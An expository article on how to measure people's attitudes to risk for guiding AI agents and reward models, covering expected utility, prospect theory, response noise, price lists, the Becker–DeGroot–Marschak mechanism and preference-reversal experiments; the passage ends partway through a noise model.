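# Eliciting human risk preferences for AI oversight: choosing, pricing and the reliability of the answers

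## Lotteries, expected utility and noisy answers

A risk preference is a person's willingness to accept uncertainty about an outcome in return for a better outcome on average. Economists and psychologists measure it by showing people gambles and recording which ones they take, or what sure sum they would accept instead. Developers of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have reason to want these measurements, because agents often have to take risks on somebody's behalf. Suppose an agent is booking a flight. It can buy a ticket today and save the user $10 for certain, or wait for a sale, with an even chance of saving $30 or nothing. Its developer describes the two plans to a few hundred people and asks which they would want.

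The developer can use the answers in three ways. One is to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's behaviour. The system then learns to behave in ways that score higher. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, list training reward models among the common uses of pairwise comparisons.

Another is to set how cautious the agent should be. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B. They also agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries for A, while Kate books B. An AI assistant given only their rankings and the probabilities could not tell them apart.

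Human answers can also serve as a standard for checking a model. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), for example, a model plays a financial adviser who must choose between a lower-risk investment and one with a higher expected return and a significant probability of loss. Judging whether the model's choice is reckless or timid requires a point of comparison, and human answers are the obvious candidate. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) accordingly cites work ranging from the classic experiments on gambles to studies of people who take risks for someone else.

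### What a lottery is worth

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) represents a lottery as a pair (x, p), which pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise. Waiting for the sale is (30, 1/2). Buying today is (10, 1), since a sure sum is a lottery with probability 1. The expected value of a lottery is its average payoff, p · x. This is $15 for waiting and $10 for buying today, so someone who cared only about the average would wait.

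The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It uses the utility of each amount of money, u(x), instead of the amount itself, x. If u(0) = 0, the lottery (x, p), which pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, has expected utility p · u(x).

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount saved. The square root of 30 is about 5.48, so the sale has an expected utility of about 2.74. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the lottery. Here it is $7.50, whose square root is about 2.74. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or $15 − $7.50 = $7.50. This person would give up half the average saving to avoid the uncertainty, and so prefers the sure $10, which has a utility of about 3.16. If buying today saved only $7, the same person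 would wait. With utility proportional to money, the certainty equivalent would be $15 and the premium zero. With u(x) = x², the certainty equivalent would be about $21 and the premium negative, which means the person is risk seeking.

The utilities come from lotteries too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the person is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 describes the same preferences. This complicates matters for a developer who pools many people's answers, because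 two people could rank every lottery identically while one cares a great deal about the outcome and the other hardly at all, and their choices would not reveal the difference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person's preferences fit this scheme exactly when they meet four conditions. The person can rank any two lotteries (completeness). The rankings contain no cycles (transitivity). For any three options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between (continuity). A preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third (the independence axiom).

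Suppose the flight booking site has a four-in-five chance of failing, in which case neither plan saves anything. The choice is now between (10, 1/5) and (30, 1/10). For the square-root person, the expected utilities fall to 0.63 and 0.55, each a fifth of its earlier value, so their order is unchanged. Under expected utility, anyone who preferred the sure $10 should still prefer the plan that could save $10. In many experiments, people switch to the larger prize once neither option is sure. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect and dispute how much of it is genuine. One proposed explanation is the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure outcome.

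"Risk aversion" has two meanings in this literature. Most economists call the square-root person risk-averse because the utility curve bends. Clatterbuck and colleagues mean an aversion to risk that remains even when the payoffs are already in units of utility. They compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them, and they conclude that the theory leaves no room for risk aversion in this sense. Kate violates the theory on this reading, because half the utility of something "more than twice as good" as B is still more than the utility of B, if going without a table counts as zero.

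The economist's reply, which they acknowledge but do not favour, is that Kate's attitude to risk belongs inside her utilities. If we measure those utilities with lotteries, as in the holiday example, A's will be less than twice B's. The two sides can agree that a certainty equivalent below the expected value, with both measured in dollars, is an observable fact they have to explain.

### Prospect theory

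As a description of what people do, expected utility has a poor record. The best-known alternative is prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, made two changes: value attaches to gains and losses from a reference point instead of to final wealth, and decision weights replace probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both parts a formula. The value function is

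v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses,

and the probability weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

A lottery (x, p) with a positive prize is then worth w(p) · v(x). For lotteries with more outcomes, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount. This fixes a flaw in the 1979 version, which could rank a lottery above one that was plainly better.

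The numbers came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who sat through three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer showed each lottery beside a series of sure sums, and the students marked which of the sums they preferred to it. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sum a student accepted and the highest the student refused. Some of the medians:

| Chance | Expected value of the gain | Win $100 | Expected value of the loss | Lose $100 |
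|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | −$50 | −$42 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students overpaid for an unlikely gain and underpaid for a likely one. The pattern reversed for losses. They would pay $8 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100, but preferred a 95% risk of losing $100 to a sure loss of $90. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

Fitting the formulas to each student separately gave median exponents of 0.88 for both gains and losses, a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and a λ of 2.25, meaning that a loss weighs a little over twice as much as a gain of the same size. A more direct question gave a similar result, with the median student wanting an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

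With these medians, w(1/2) is about 0.42, and the certainty equivalent of (30, 1/2) is about $11.20. Someone with the median parameters would wait for the sale, while someone with square-root utility would buy today. Their certainty equivalents differ by only a few dollars, but that is enough to change what the agent should do. Tversky and Kahneman relied more on the qualitative pattern than on the estimates, because a parametric fit tests the chosen curve along with the theory, and 25 students are a small sample for estimating a universal constant.

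### Noise in the answers

People often say "buy" on Monday and "wait" on Thursday when faced with the same choice, and nothing so far allows for this. Chen and Liu cite evidence that consistency in risky choices averages about 75–85%. In the 1992 experiment, certainty equivalents for the same lottery in successive sessions had an average correlation of only .55 across students.

The usual way to model this response noise keeps a fixed utility U(X) for each lottery and makes the answer a matter of chance:

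P(choose X over Y) = F(U(X) − U(Y)).

F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, so people choose two equally good options equally often, and they choose the better option more often as the utility gap widens. If F is the same for every pair, an analyst can rank options that nobody has compared directly. For example, if people pick X over Z 80% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, X must have higher utility than Y. *Time will tell* (2018) traces this argument to Fechner in 1860 and Thurstone in 1927.

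The most common F is the logistic curve:

P(choose X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(U(X) − U(Y)))),

where k measures how closely answers follow utility. For the square-root person the gap between the two flight plans is 3.16 − 2.74 = 0.42. With k = 1, the person picks the sure $10 about 60% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With k = 5 the figure is 89%. Two independent answers would then agree about 81% of the time, within the range that Chen and Liu report. So ordinary consistency is compatible with people answering against their own preference on roughly one question in nine, at least for questions with a gap of this size. The same logistic formula, under the name Bradley–Terry–Luce, is the one that researchers use to learn reward functions from human feedback.

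Choices alone reveal only the product of k and the utility gap, so a careless person with strong preferences looks like a careful person with weak ones until the analyst fixes the scale of utility, for instance by setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the utility of receiving nothing to 0.

In the formula above, the noise enters after the person has worked out the expected utilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid contrast this with random expected utility, in which the utility function varies from one occasion to the next and the person applies it without error. A person with added noise sometimes takes $9 when $10 is on offer, which never happens under random expected utility. They also point out that random-looking data can come from differences between people. If 60% of the developer's respondents say "buy today", everyone may be wavering, or 60% may firmly want the sure saving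 while 40% firmly don't. With one answer from each person, the developer can't tell which. This matters because a single compromise setting might suit the waverers but would serve the divided group badly.

Noise can also distort comparisons between people, so that the more risk-averse person chooses the safe option less often. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives an example with Anne and Bob, who both have power utility functions, the standard family that includes the square root. Anne's utility curve bends more, which makes her more risk-averse, and her answers are less noisy. In the model, when they choose between $8 for sure and an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure sum 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If every amount is tripled, Anne takes it 62% of the time and Bob 65%.

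Tripling the stakes multiplies Bob's utility gap by about 2.2 and Anne's by only about 1.2, because her curve is flatter at high amounts, while the noise stays the same. Sung and Wincelberg prove that for this family of curves there is always a pair of lotteries that produces such a reversal, whatever noise the two people have. They see this as a reason to use other utility curves, and they cite experimental evidence that the predicted reversals do not always occur. Whichever curve is right, the share of safe answers is a poor measure of risk aversion when people differ in noise or face different stakes.

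All of this assumes that a preference is different from the answer a person gives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice without being identical to it. Some economists instead hold the "revealed preference" view, that preferences merely represent what people choose or are disposed to choose. The first view seems more useful for AI oversight. Someone who says "buy" on Monday and "wait" on Thursday may have made a mistake on one of the days, through inattention or a misreading. They may also have had different needs on the two days, or no settled view at all, since a forced choice produces an answer either way. An agent should respond differently in each case, but a record of the choices isn't enough to determine which case it is.

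An answer is therefore evidence whose strength depends on the noise. At 89% reliability, a single "buy today" favours the hypothesis that the person prefers the sure saving by about eight to one. Asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of getting that person's preference wrong from 11% to about 3%, provided the errors are independent. Repetition does not correct for an influence that pushes every answer the same way, and the format of the question could plausibly be such an influence.

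## The formats: choosing, pricing and price lists

The developer can ask about the flight as a choice between saving $10 for certain and having an even chance of saving $30, or can ask what certain saving would be exactly as good as that even chance. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) calls a question with two options a choice task and a question that asks for a number a valuation task. It counts price lists as valuation tasks, although the person filling one in only makes choices.

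### A single choice

In a choice task, a person picks one of two lotteries. In a paid experiment, the experimenter then plays out the chosen lottery and pays any winnings. Because nobody gains by picking the lottery they like less, *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 2018) treats the single choice as the "gold standard" for revealing a preference.

The trouble is how little it reveals. Economists often summarise an attitude to risk by one number, r, in the utility function

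u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

which becomes the logarithm of x at r = 1. A risk-neutral person has r = 0, the square-root person from the flight example has r = 0.5, and a negative r means risk seeking. Someone with an r of about 0.37 would be indifferent between a sure $10 and an even chance of $30. "Buy today" therefore puts r above 0.37, "wait" puts it below, and that is all the developer learns.

More questions would narrow the range, but paying for every answer creates a problem. Brown and Healy point out in *Separated Decisions* that the payment from one decision may affect what a person wants in another. For example, someone who has just won $30 may be more willing to gamble on the next question. Experimenters usually address this with the random incentive system, in which the person answers every question and the experimenter then pays for only one, chosen at random. This works if people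 answer each question as though it were the only one, which economists call isolation.

### Naming a price

A person who is selling something usually has a reason to ask for more than it is worth to them. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a way round this in 1964. For the lottery (30, 1/2), it goes as follows:

1. The person receives a ticket for the lottery and writes down the lowest price at which they would sell it.
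2. The experimenter draws an offer at random, here any amount from $0 to $30 with equal likelihood.
3. If the offer is at least the written price, the person sells the ticket and receives the offer. If it is lower, the person keeps the ticket and plays the lottery.

The ticket is worth $7.50 to the square-root person. If this person writes $10, an offer of $9 fails, and they keep a ticket worth $7.50 to them instead of getting $9 in cash. If they write $5, an offer of $6 buys the ticket for less than it is worth to them. Misstating the value makes no difference when the offer falls outside the range between the written price and $7.50. The truthful price is best because the written price determines only whether the ticket sells, while the offer sets the amount paid.

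However, writing $7.50 is only slightly better than writing a nearby amount. For the square-root person, taking part and writing $7.50 is as good as receiving $15.05 for certain. Writing $10 reduces this to $14.91, and writing $5 reduces it to $14.90. An answer that is wrong by a third costs the person only about 15 cents, which gives them little reason to think hard about it.

The risk attitude is easy to compute from the price. Subtracting the price from the expected value gives the risk premium, and r is 0.5, the value that makes the utility of $7.50 equal to half the utility of $30.

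The argument for truthfulness has a gap, though, because it covers only one offer at a time, and the person has to write the price before any offer arrives. In effect, the person is choosing among large lotteries, each made up of the ticket and many possible cash payments. Even if $9 is better than the ticket, we need the independence axiom to conclude that replacing the ticket with $9 improves a large lottery. Holt (1986) raised this problem for experiments that pay out on randomly selected pricing questions, and Karni and Safra (1987) argued that it could explain why people's prices disagree with their choices.

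Consider someone who takes sure sums at face value but marks down any gamble that could pay nothing to 80% of its average. Freeman and colleagues use a weighting of this type in one of their models. Offered the ticket or a sure $13, this person takes the $13, because the ticket is worth only $12. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, though, any positive price leaves some chance of going home with nothing. The 20% markdown applies whatever the person writes, so the best price is the one with the highest average payoff, which is $15. The experimenter would record a risk-neutral person who nevertheless turns down the ticket for $13. (Choosing one option while pricing the other higher is a preference reversal, and there are other explanations for it.)

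This only happens if the person multiplies all the chances through. Someone with the same preferences who considers each offer separately will truthfully write $12. Brown and Healy credit Segal with showing that people who both multiply the chances through and judge each possible draw on its own merits must satisfy the independence axiom. So the mechanism can still work when people violate the axiom, provided they consider each offer separately. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

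### Price lists

A price list replaces the blank with a column of choices. To price the ticket, an experimenter could offer a choice between it and $1 in the top row, $2 in the next, and so on up to $29. Someone who chooses the ticket over $7 but $8 over the ticket has a certainty equivalent between $7 and $8. The experimenter then picks one row at random and gives the person what they chose in it. Clatterbuck and colleagues include price lists among the hypothetical tests a developer could use to learn about users' attitudes to risk.

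Many economists prefer lists because people find choosing easier than producing a number. But as Freeman and colleagues observe, a list paid in this way is a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism with a limited set of offers. The random row serves as the random offer, so Karni and Safra's objection applies too.

The best-known list, which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, varies a probability instead of a sure sum. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount.

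| Row | Chance of the higher amount | Average of A | Average of B | r at which A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
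| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none: B is always better |

A risk-neutral person goes by the averages and takes A in the first four rows, then B. More risk-averse people stay with A for longer. The last column turns the switch into a range for r. In row 6, for example, it is the solution of

0.6 · 2^(1−r) + 0.4 · 1.6^(1−r) = 0.6 · 3.85^(1−r) + 0.4 · 0.1^(1−r),

which is about 0.41. People with a higher r take A in that row, and people with a lower r take B. Someone who takes A in row 6 and B in row 7 therefore has an r between 0.41 and 0.68. The square-root person is in this group. Even the "risk-neutral" pattern of four A's covers everything from −0.14 to 0.15.

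These ranges assume that people take the stated probabilities at face value. Suppose someone's utility is proportional to money, but they weight probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ = 0.61. This person prefers B once its higher amount has a weight above about 0.45. A 50% chance has a weight of only 0.42, so they choose A in row 5 and switch to B in row 6. The table then gives an r between 0.15 and 0.41, although their utility curve is straight. This may not matter much if the developer only wants to predict similar choices, but it does matter if the agent will use r to weigh much larger sums.

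Some people switch more than once. *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking* (Freeman and Mayraz, 2018) reports that 13% of Holt and Laury's subjects did so in their first low-stakes list, and Brown and Healy cite a study of Rwandan adults in which more than half did. Analysts then either count the A choices or treat the whole stretch between the first and last switch as the range.

### Sums, prizes and probabilities

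The blank in a valuation task need not be a sure sum. O'Donoghue and colleagues give examples in which the person fills in a prize or a probability instead. A probability that makes a lottery as good as a fixed alternative is called a probability equivalent, and an experimenter can elicit it with a list or with a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism that draws a random probability. Here is how two people without any noise in their answers would respond to three versions of the flight question:

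| Question | Square-root utility | Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What sure saving is as good as an even chance of $30? | $7.50 | $11.20 |
| What prize, at an even chance, is as good as a sure $10? | $40 | $26.80 |
| What chance of $30 is as good as a sure $10? | 58% | 42% |

All three answers from the square-root person give an r of 0.5. For the person with the median parameters, an analyst who ignores probability weighting gets an r of 0.30 from the sure sum and from the prize, but 0.21 from the probability. A developer who asked half the users for sums and half for probabilities could therefore find a difference in caution between the two groups where none exists.

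Real answers may also differ for other reasons. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) proposed that people give extra weight to whichever quantity they have to fill in, so they focus more on the prizes when asked for an amount of money and more on the odds when asked for a probability. O'Donoghue and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Shubatt and Yang, in which noisy perception of values makes different valuation tasks give conflicting results even though the underlying preference is stable.

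### The same choice, alone and in a list

If people consider each choice in isolation, they should choose the same way whether a choice stands alone or sits in the middle of a list. Freeman and colleagues tested this with 571 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Some chose once between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. For others, this choice was row 11 of a 26-row list in which the chance of $4 fell from 100% to 50%. When the choice stood alone, 77% of people took the sure $3, compared with 55% when it was in the list.

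Freeman and Mayraz found nearly the same thing with 1,560 workers and a list of seven rows. In their main comparison, between a sure $1 and an 85% chance of $1.40, 77% chose the dollar when the choice was presented alone and 59% did when it was part of the list.

The gap mostly goes away when the safer option is also a gamble. Both teams scaled all the chances down. Brown and Healy ran a similar comparison with Ohio State University students, who chose between an even chance of $10 or $5 and a 70% chance of $15. None of these comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between the single choice and the ordinary list.

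| Experiment | Safer option | Chose it alone | Chose it in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | $3 for sure | 77% | 55% |
| Freeman and Mayraz | $1 for sure | 77% | 59% |
| Freeman and colleagues | 50% chance of $3 | 70% | 62% |
| Freeman and Mayraz | 40% chance of $1 | 45% | 49% |
| Brown and Healy | $10 or $5, even chance | 44% | 48% |

Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland blame random payment. Someone might prefer a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3, but prefer the sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4. If both choices are in a two-row list and one row is paid at random, taking the gamble in the first row leaves at least a 5% chance of ending with nothing, whatever they choose in the second. The $3 is then no longer certain, so it loses the special appeal of certainty. When all the chances are lower, no option is certain to begin with, so there is no reason for choices to shift either way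 in a list.

This explanation fits the pattern well. A tendency to switch in the middle of a list does not account for the result, because the share choosing the sure $3 in the list was still only 61% after excluding the 32 people who switched exactly there. But the explanation relies on a certainty effect that barely appeared in the team's own single choices (77% against 70%, a difference that could easily be chance). Random payment also made no detectable difference to people who answered two single questions on separate screens.

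Freeman and Mayraz tested this explanation by giving some people the same list but telling them beforehand that only the row with the 85% chance would count. The $1 was therefore certain for these people, so if random payment explained the difference, they should have taken it as often as people facing a single choice. But 65% took it, which was significantly below the 77% for the single choice and not significantly above the 59% for the ordinary list.

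A possible reason is that almost a quarter of this group, according to the record of clicks, went straight to the row that counted. Of these people, 75% took the dollar, compared with 61% of those who began elsewhere. Their other answers showed no sign that they were simply more cautious. Freeman had expected the certainty explanation to hold up, while Mayraz had doubted that people would think through the payment scheme at all.

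Freeman and Mayraz suggest that people are unsure what they want and become less unsure as they consider more rows. Until then, they value a gamble at the lowest figure that seems reasonable to them. Someone who thinks the 85% chance of $1.40 could be worth anything from $0.90 to $1.10 will take the sure dollar. If working through the list rules out everything below $1.05, they will take the gamble. The value of a sure dollar never changes, so the list can only make people more willing to gamble. When both options are gambles, both values can rise, so the preference can shift either way. Freeman and Mayraz devised this explanation after seeing the results, and they propose testing it by asking the single question, then the list, then the single question again, to see whether people have become more willing to take the risk.

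Brown and Healy's results complicate the case against random payment. They also had a group who saw the whole list knowing which row would count, and only 30% of that group chose the safer option, compared with 48% when the row was random. They conclude that random payment distorts answers in a list, and that showing people the list has an opposite effect that cancelled it out. With about 60 students in each group and a p-value of 0.041, the evidence for two effects of equal size is weak. The difference is also in the opposite direction to the small one Freeman and Mayraz found, although Freeman and Mayraz used a safe option that was certain, unlike Brown and Healy.

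When Brown and Healy showed the rows on separate screens in random order, the distortion disappeared. The safer option was chosen by 41% of students under random payment and 44% of those who knew which row would count. But a third of the students who saw separate screens under random payment switched back from B to A at least once, compared with 5% of those who saw the list. Brown and Healy think the inconsistency is real and that lists hide it. Some of it may be error, though, since four of the 61 students with separate screens turned down a certain $15 for an even chance of $10 or $5. Nobody who saw the list did this.

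In *Choice lists and 'standard patterns' of risk-taking*, Bouchouicha, Vieider and Wu also report systematic context effects when they compare lists with the individual choices in them. Lists therefore seem to affect people's answers, at least where one option is certain, but how to handle this depends on which answer counts as the preference. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland take the single choice as the standard and recommend that anyone using a list also give the single question to a separate group, to check for bias. Freeman and Mayraz suspect that the list comes closer to what people want once they have thought about it. On their view, a developer who wants to predict what an inexperienced user would pick should ask the single question, while one who wants the agent to act on the user's considered preference has a reason to use the list.

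## When people choose one gamble and price the other higher

People's answers differ more between choosing and pricing than between single questions and lists. People often put the higher price on the lottery they turned down, which is called a preference reversal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce such reversals. The two psychologists had found in earlier work that choices depended mainly on a gamble's probabilities, while prices depended more on the amounts of money. So they paired bets with nearly the same expected value. One, the P-bet, had a high chance of winning a modest amount. The other, the $-bet, had a lower chance of winning a larger amount. Here is one of their pairs, in the dollar version that Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*,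 later used:

P-bet: 35/36 chance of winning $4, 1/36 chance of losing $1

$-bet: 11/36 chance of winning $16, 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The P-bet pays (35 · 4 − 1 · 1)/36 on average, or about $3.86. The $-bet pays (11 · 16 − 25 · 1.50)/36 on average, or about $3.85. Someone who cared only about the average would be nearly indifferent between them.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made hypothetical choices between the bets in such pairs and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the P-bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Of the 173, 127 gave the $-bet the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The choices they later contradicted averaged about 3, the same as the choices they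 stuck to, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

The second experiment asked for buying prices instead, which are usually lower than selling prices. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider.

The table gives the share of reversals among the pairs in which people had chosen each bet.

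| Experiment | Bets | Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | real | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, selling prices | imaginary | 56% | about 10% |
| Grether and Plott, selling prices | real | 70% | 13% |

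### What incentives change

The economists Grether and Plott designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among people who had chosen the P-bet, the reversal rate rose from 56% to 70% when the bets were real, which counts against the obvious suspicion that students gave careless answers because they had nothing at stake.

Despite that increase, reversals in this direction made up a similar share of all choices, about 25% with real bets and 27% with imaginary ones. The students playing for money chose the P-bet only 36% of the time, compared with 48% for the others, so the 70% applies to fewer choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, both with bets that made money on average and with bets that lost money.

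A simple model of error doesn't fit the results of the 1971 experiments. Suppose each person has one true preference in each pair and gets it wrong at a fixed rate when choosing and at another fixed rate when pricing. If both rates are below half, errors can shrink a majority towards an even split but can't reverse it. In all three experiments, however, the choices leaned slightly towards the P-bet (51%, 53% and 57%), while 61–88% of the prices favoured the $-bet. The third experiment was too small to be strong evidence by itself.

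The model more plausibly explains the results for Grether and Plott's real bets, because both the choices and the prices favoured the $-bet. But it fits their data only if nearly a third of the choices were mistakes. People asked the same question twice would then give the same answer only about 57% of the time, well below the 75–85% usual for risky choices. Perhaps people err more when two bets are this close in average value.

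Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference reversals*, compared experiments with different incentives and concluded that incentives change the pattern of answers more than the overall number of reversals. A stable preference plus random error described the answers fairly well when the payment scheme rewarded truthful prices, but not when the bets were imaginary. Most people who train reward models collect hypothetical judgements, so they have reason to worry more about reversals than the paid experiments alone would suggest.

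### Cycles, overpricing and the payment rule

One explanation is that both answers are accurate and people's preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $6.50. If these prices are what the bets are worth to them, they prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, value the $-bet the same as $6.50, prefer $6.50 to $3.50, and value $3.50 the same as the P-bet. A trader could sell them the $-bet for $6.50, swap it for the P-bet, and buy the P-bet back for $3.50. They would end up with no bet and $3 less, having agreed to every trade. If preferences are intransitive, the cycle should still appear when people only make choices and never name a price.

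Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that the inconsistency arose in the pricing. In their explanation, a person pricing a bet starts from the amount it could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but tends not to adjust far enough. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. Adjusting too little hardly affects the price of the P-bet, because its starting point of $4 is already close to any sensible price, but it greatly inflates the price of the $-bet, which starts at $16.

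Their data fit this well. In the first experiment, the selling prices of the $-bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those of the P-bets averaged 7 cents below. In the second, which had 49 pairs of bets, the ratio of the two winning amounts correlated .55 with the number of people who priced the $-bet higher, but almost not at all (−.03) with the number who chose the P-bet. The difference in possible losses affected choices but had no such effect on prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss and 34% when it had the smaller.

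Later researchers used the term scale compatibility for the general idea that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as their answer. It predicts that most reversals happen because people price the $-bet too high, and that the usual reversals will become rarer if people answer in probabilities instead of dollars.

According to the third account, reversals come from the payment mechanism, which may not elicit truthful prices from people who violate the independence axiom. This can't explain every reversal, because people also reverse their preferences over imaginary bets, where no payment can distort the answer. Under this account, reversals should also disappear with a payment scheme that doesn't depend on the axiom.

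Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, describe two tests of this. Cox and Epstein (1989) had people value both bets in a pair. Each person then played the bet they had valued more highly, and the experimenters bought the other for a flat fee. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) used prices only to rank the bets, so the exact price didn't affect the payment. If the experimenters picked the pricing task for payment, the person played the bet they had priced higher; if they picked the choice task, the person played the bet they had chosen. Reversals persisted in both experiments.

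Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also separated intransitive preferences from mispricing. They added a sure sum of money and asked people to choose between it and each bet. Suppose someone chose the P-bet over the $-bet but priced the $-bet higher, and the sure sum lies between the two prices. According to the prices, this person should take the sum over the P-bet and the $-bet over the sum. If they make both of those choices, their preferences are intransitive; otherwise, they mispriced at least one bet.

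| Sure sum or P-bet? | Sure sum or $-bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $-bet | Intransitive choices | 10% |
| Sum | Sum | $-bet overpriced | 66% |
| P-bet | $-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6% |
| P-bet | Sum | Both mispriced | 18% |

In the first row, the choices alone are circular, so pricing doesn't explain the reversal. In the second, the person priced the $-bet above the sure sum but then chose the sum over the bet, so they overpriced the bet. People overpriced the $-bet, sometimes while also underpricing the P-bet, in 84% of the reversals that the method could classify.

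This is strong evidence against intransitivity as the main cause. The 10% may even be too high, since a single mistake in three choices can produce a circle. Calling a bet "overpriced" treats the choices as the measure of what it is worth. Someone who trusted the prices more could say that people undervalue the $-bet when they choose. The experiment shows that the disagreement arises mostly between pricing and choosing, and much less among the choices themselves.

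### Answering in probabilities

Collins and James tested the other prediction of scale compatibility by changing the units of the answer. They recruited 60 people, each of whom made 90 decisions, and paid for one decision picked at random. In the money version, people named selling prices for lotteries such as a 70% chance of $12 (a P-bet) and a 25% chance of $40 (a $-bet). In the probability version, they started with cash and named the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange for the cash. A computer then drew a chance at random and exchanged the cash for it if it was higher than the one they had named.

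Suppose someone would give up $10 for a 35% chance of $40, and $8 for a 75% chance of $12. This person values the chance of $40 more, so they should pick it when choosing between the two lotteries. Picking the chance of $12 is a reversal in the usual direction. Collins and James built the later choices from each person's answers. They raised the winning chance of the lottery the person should pick by one or two percentage points and lowered the other's by a similar amount, so that a consistent person would never face a tie.

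Reversals fell from 48% of all pairs in the money version to 27% in the probability version. The share of people who reversed in at least four of the five pairs fell from 27% to 5%.

To see whether noise could account for the rest, Collins and James used a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which the chance of choosing lottery A over lottery B is

P(choose A over B) = f(U(A) − U(M)) / [f(U(A) − U(M)) + f(U(B) − U(M))].

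U is expected utility, and f is a function that is zero at zero and never falls as its input rises. M is the best lottery whose chance of paying at least any given amount is no higher than A's or B's. If A is a P-bet with a 70% chance of $12 and B is a $-bet with a 25% chance of $40, M is a 25% chance of $12. The P-bet's advantage over M is a 45-percentage-point higher chance of winning, and the $-bet's is a prize $28 larger. In the model, the larger a lottery's advantage, the more often people choose it. They never choose a lottery with no advantage, so this model, unlike the logistic model, rules out taking $9 when $10 is on offer.

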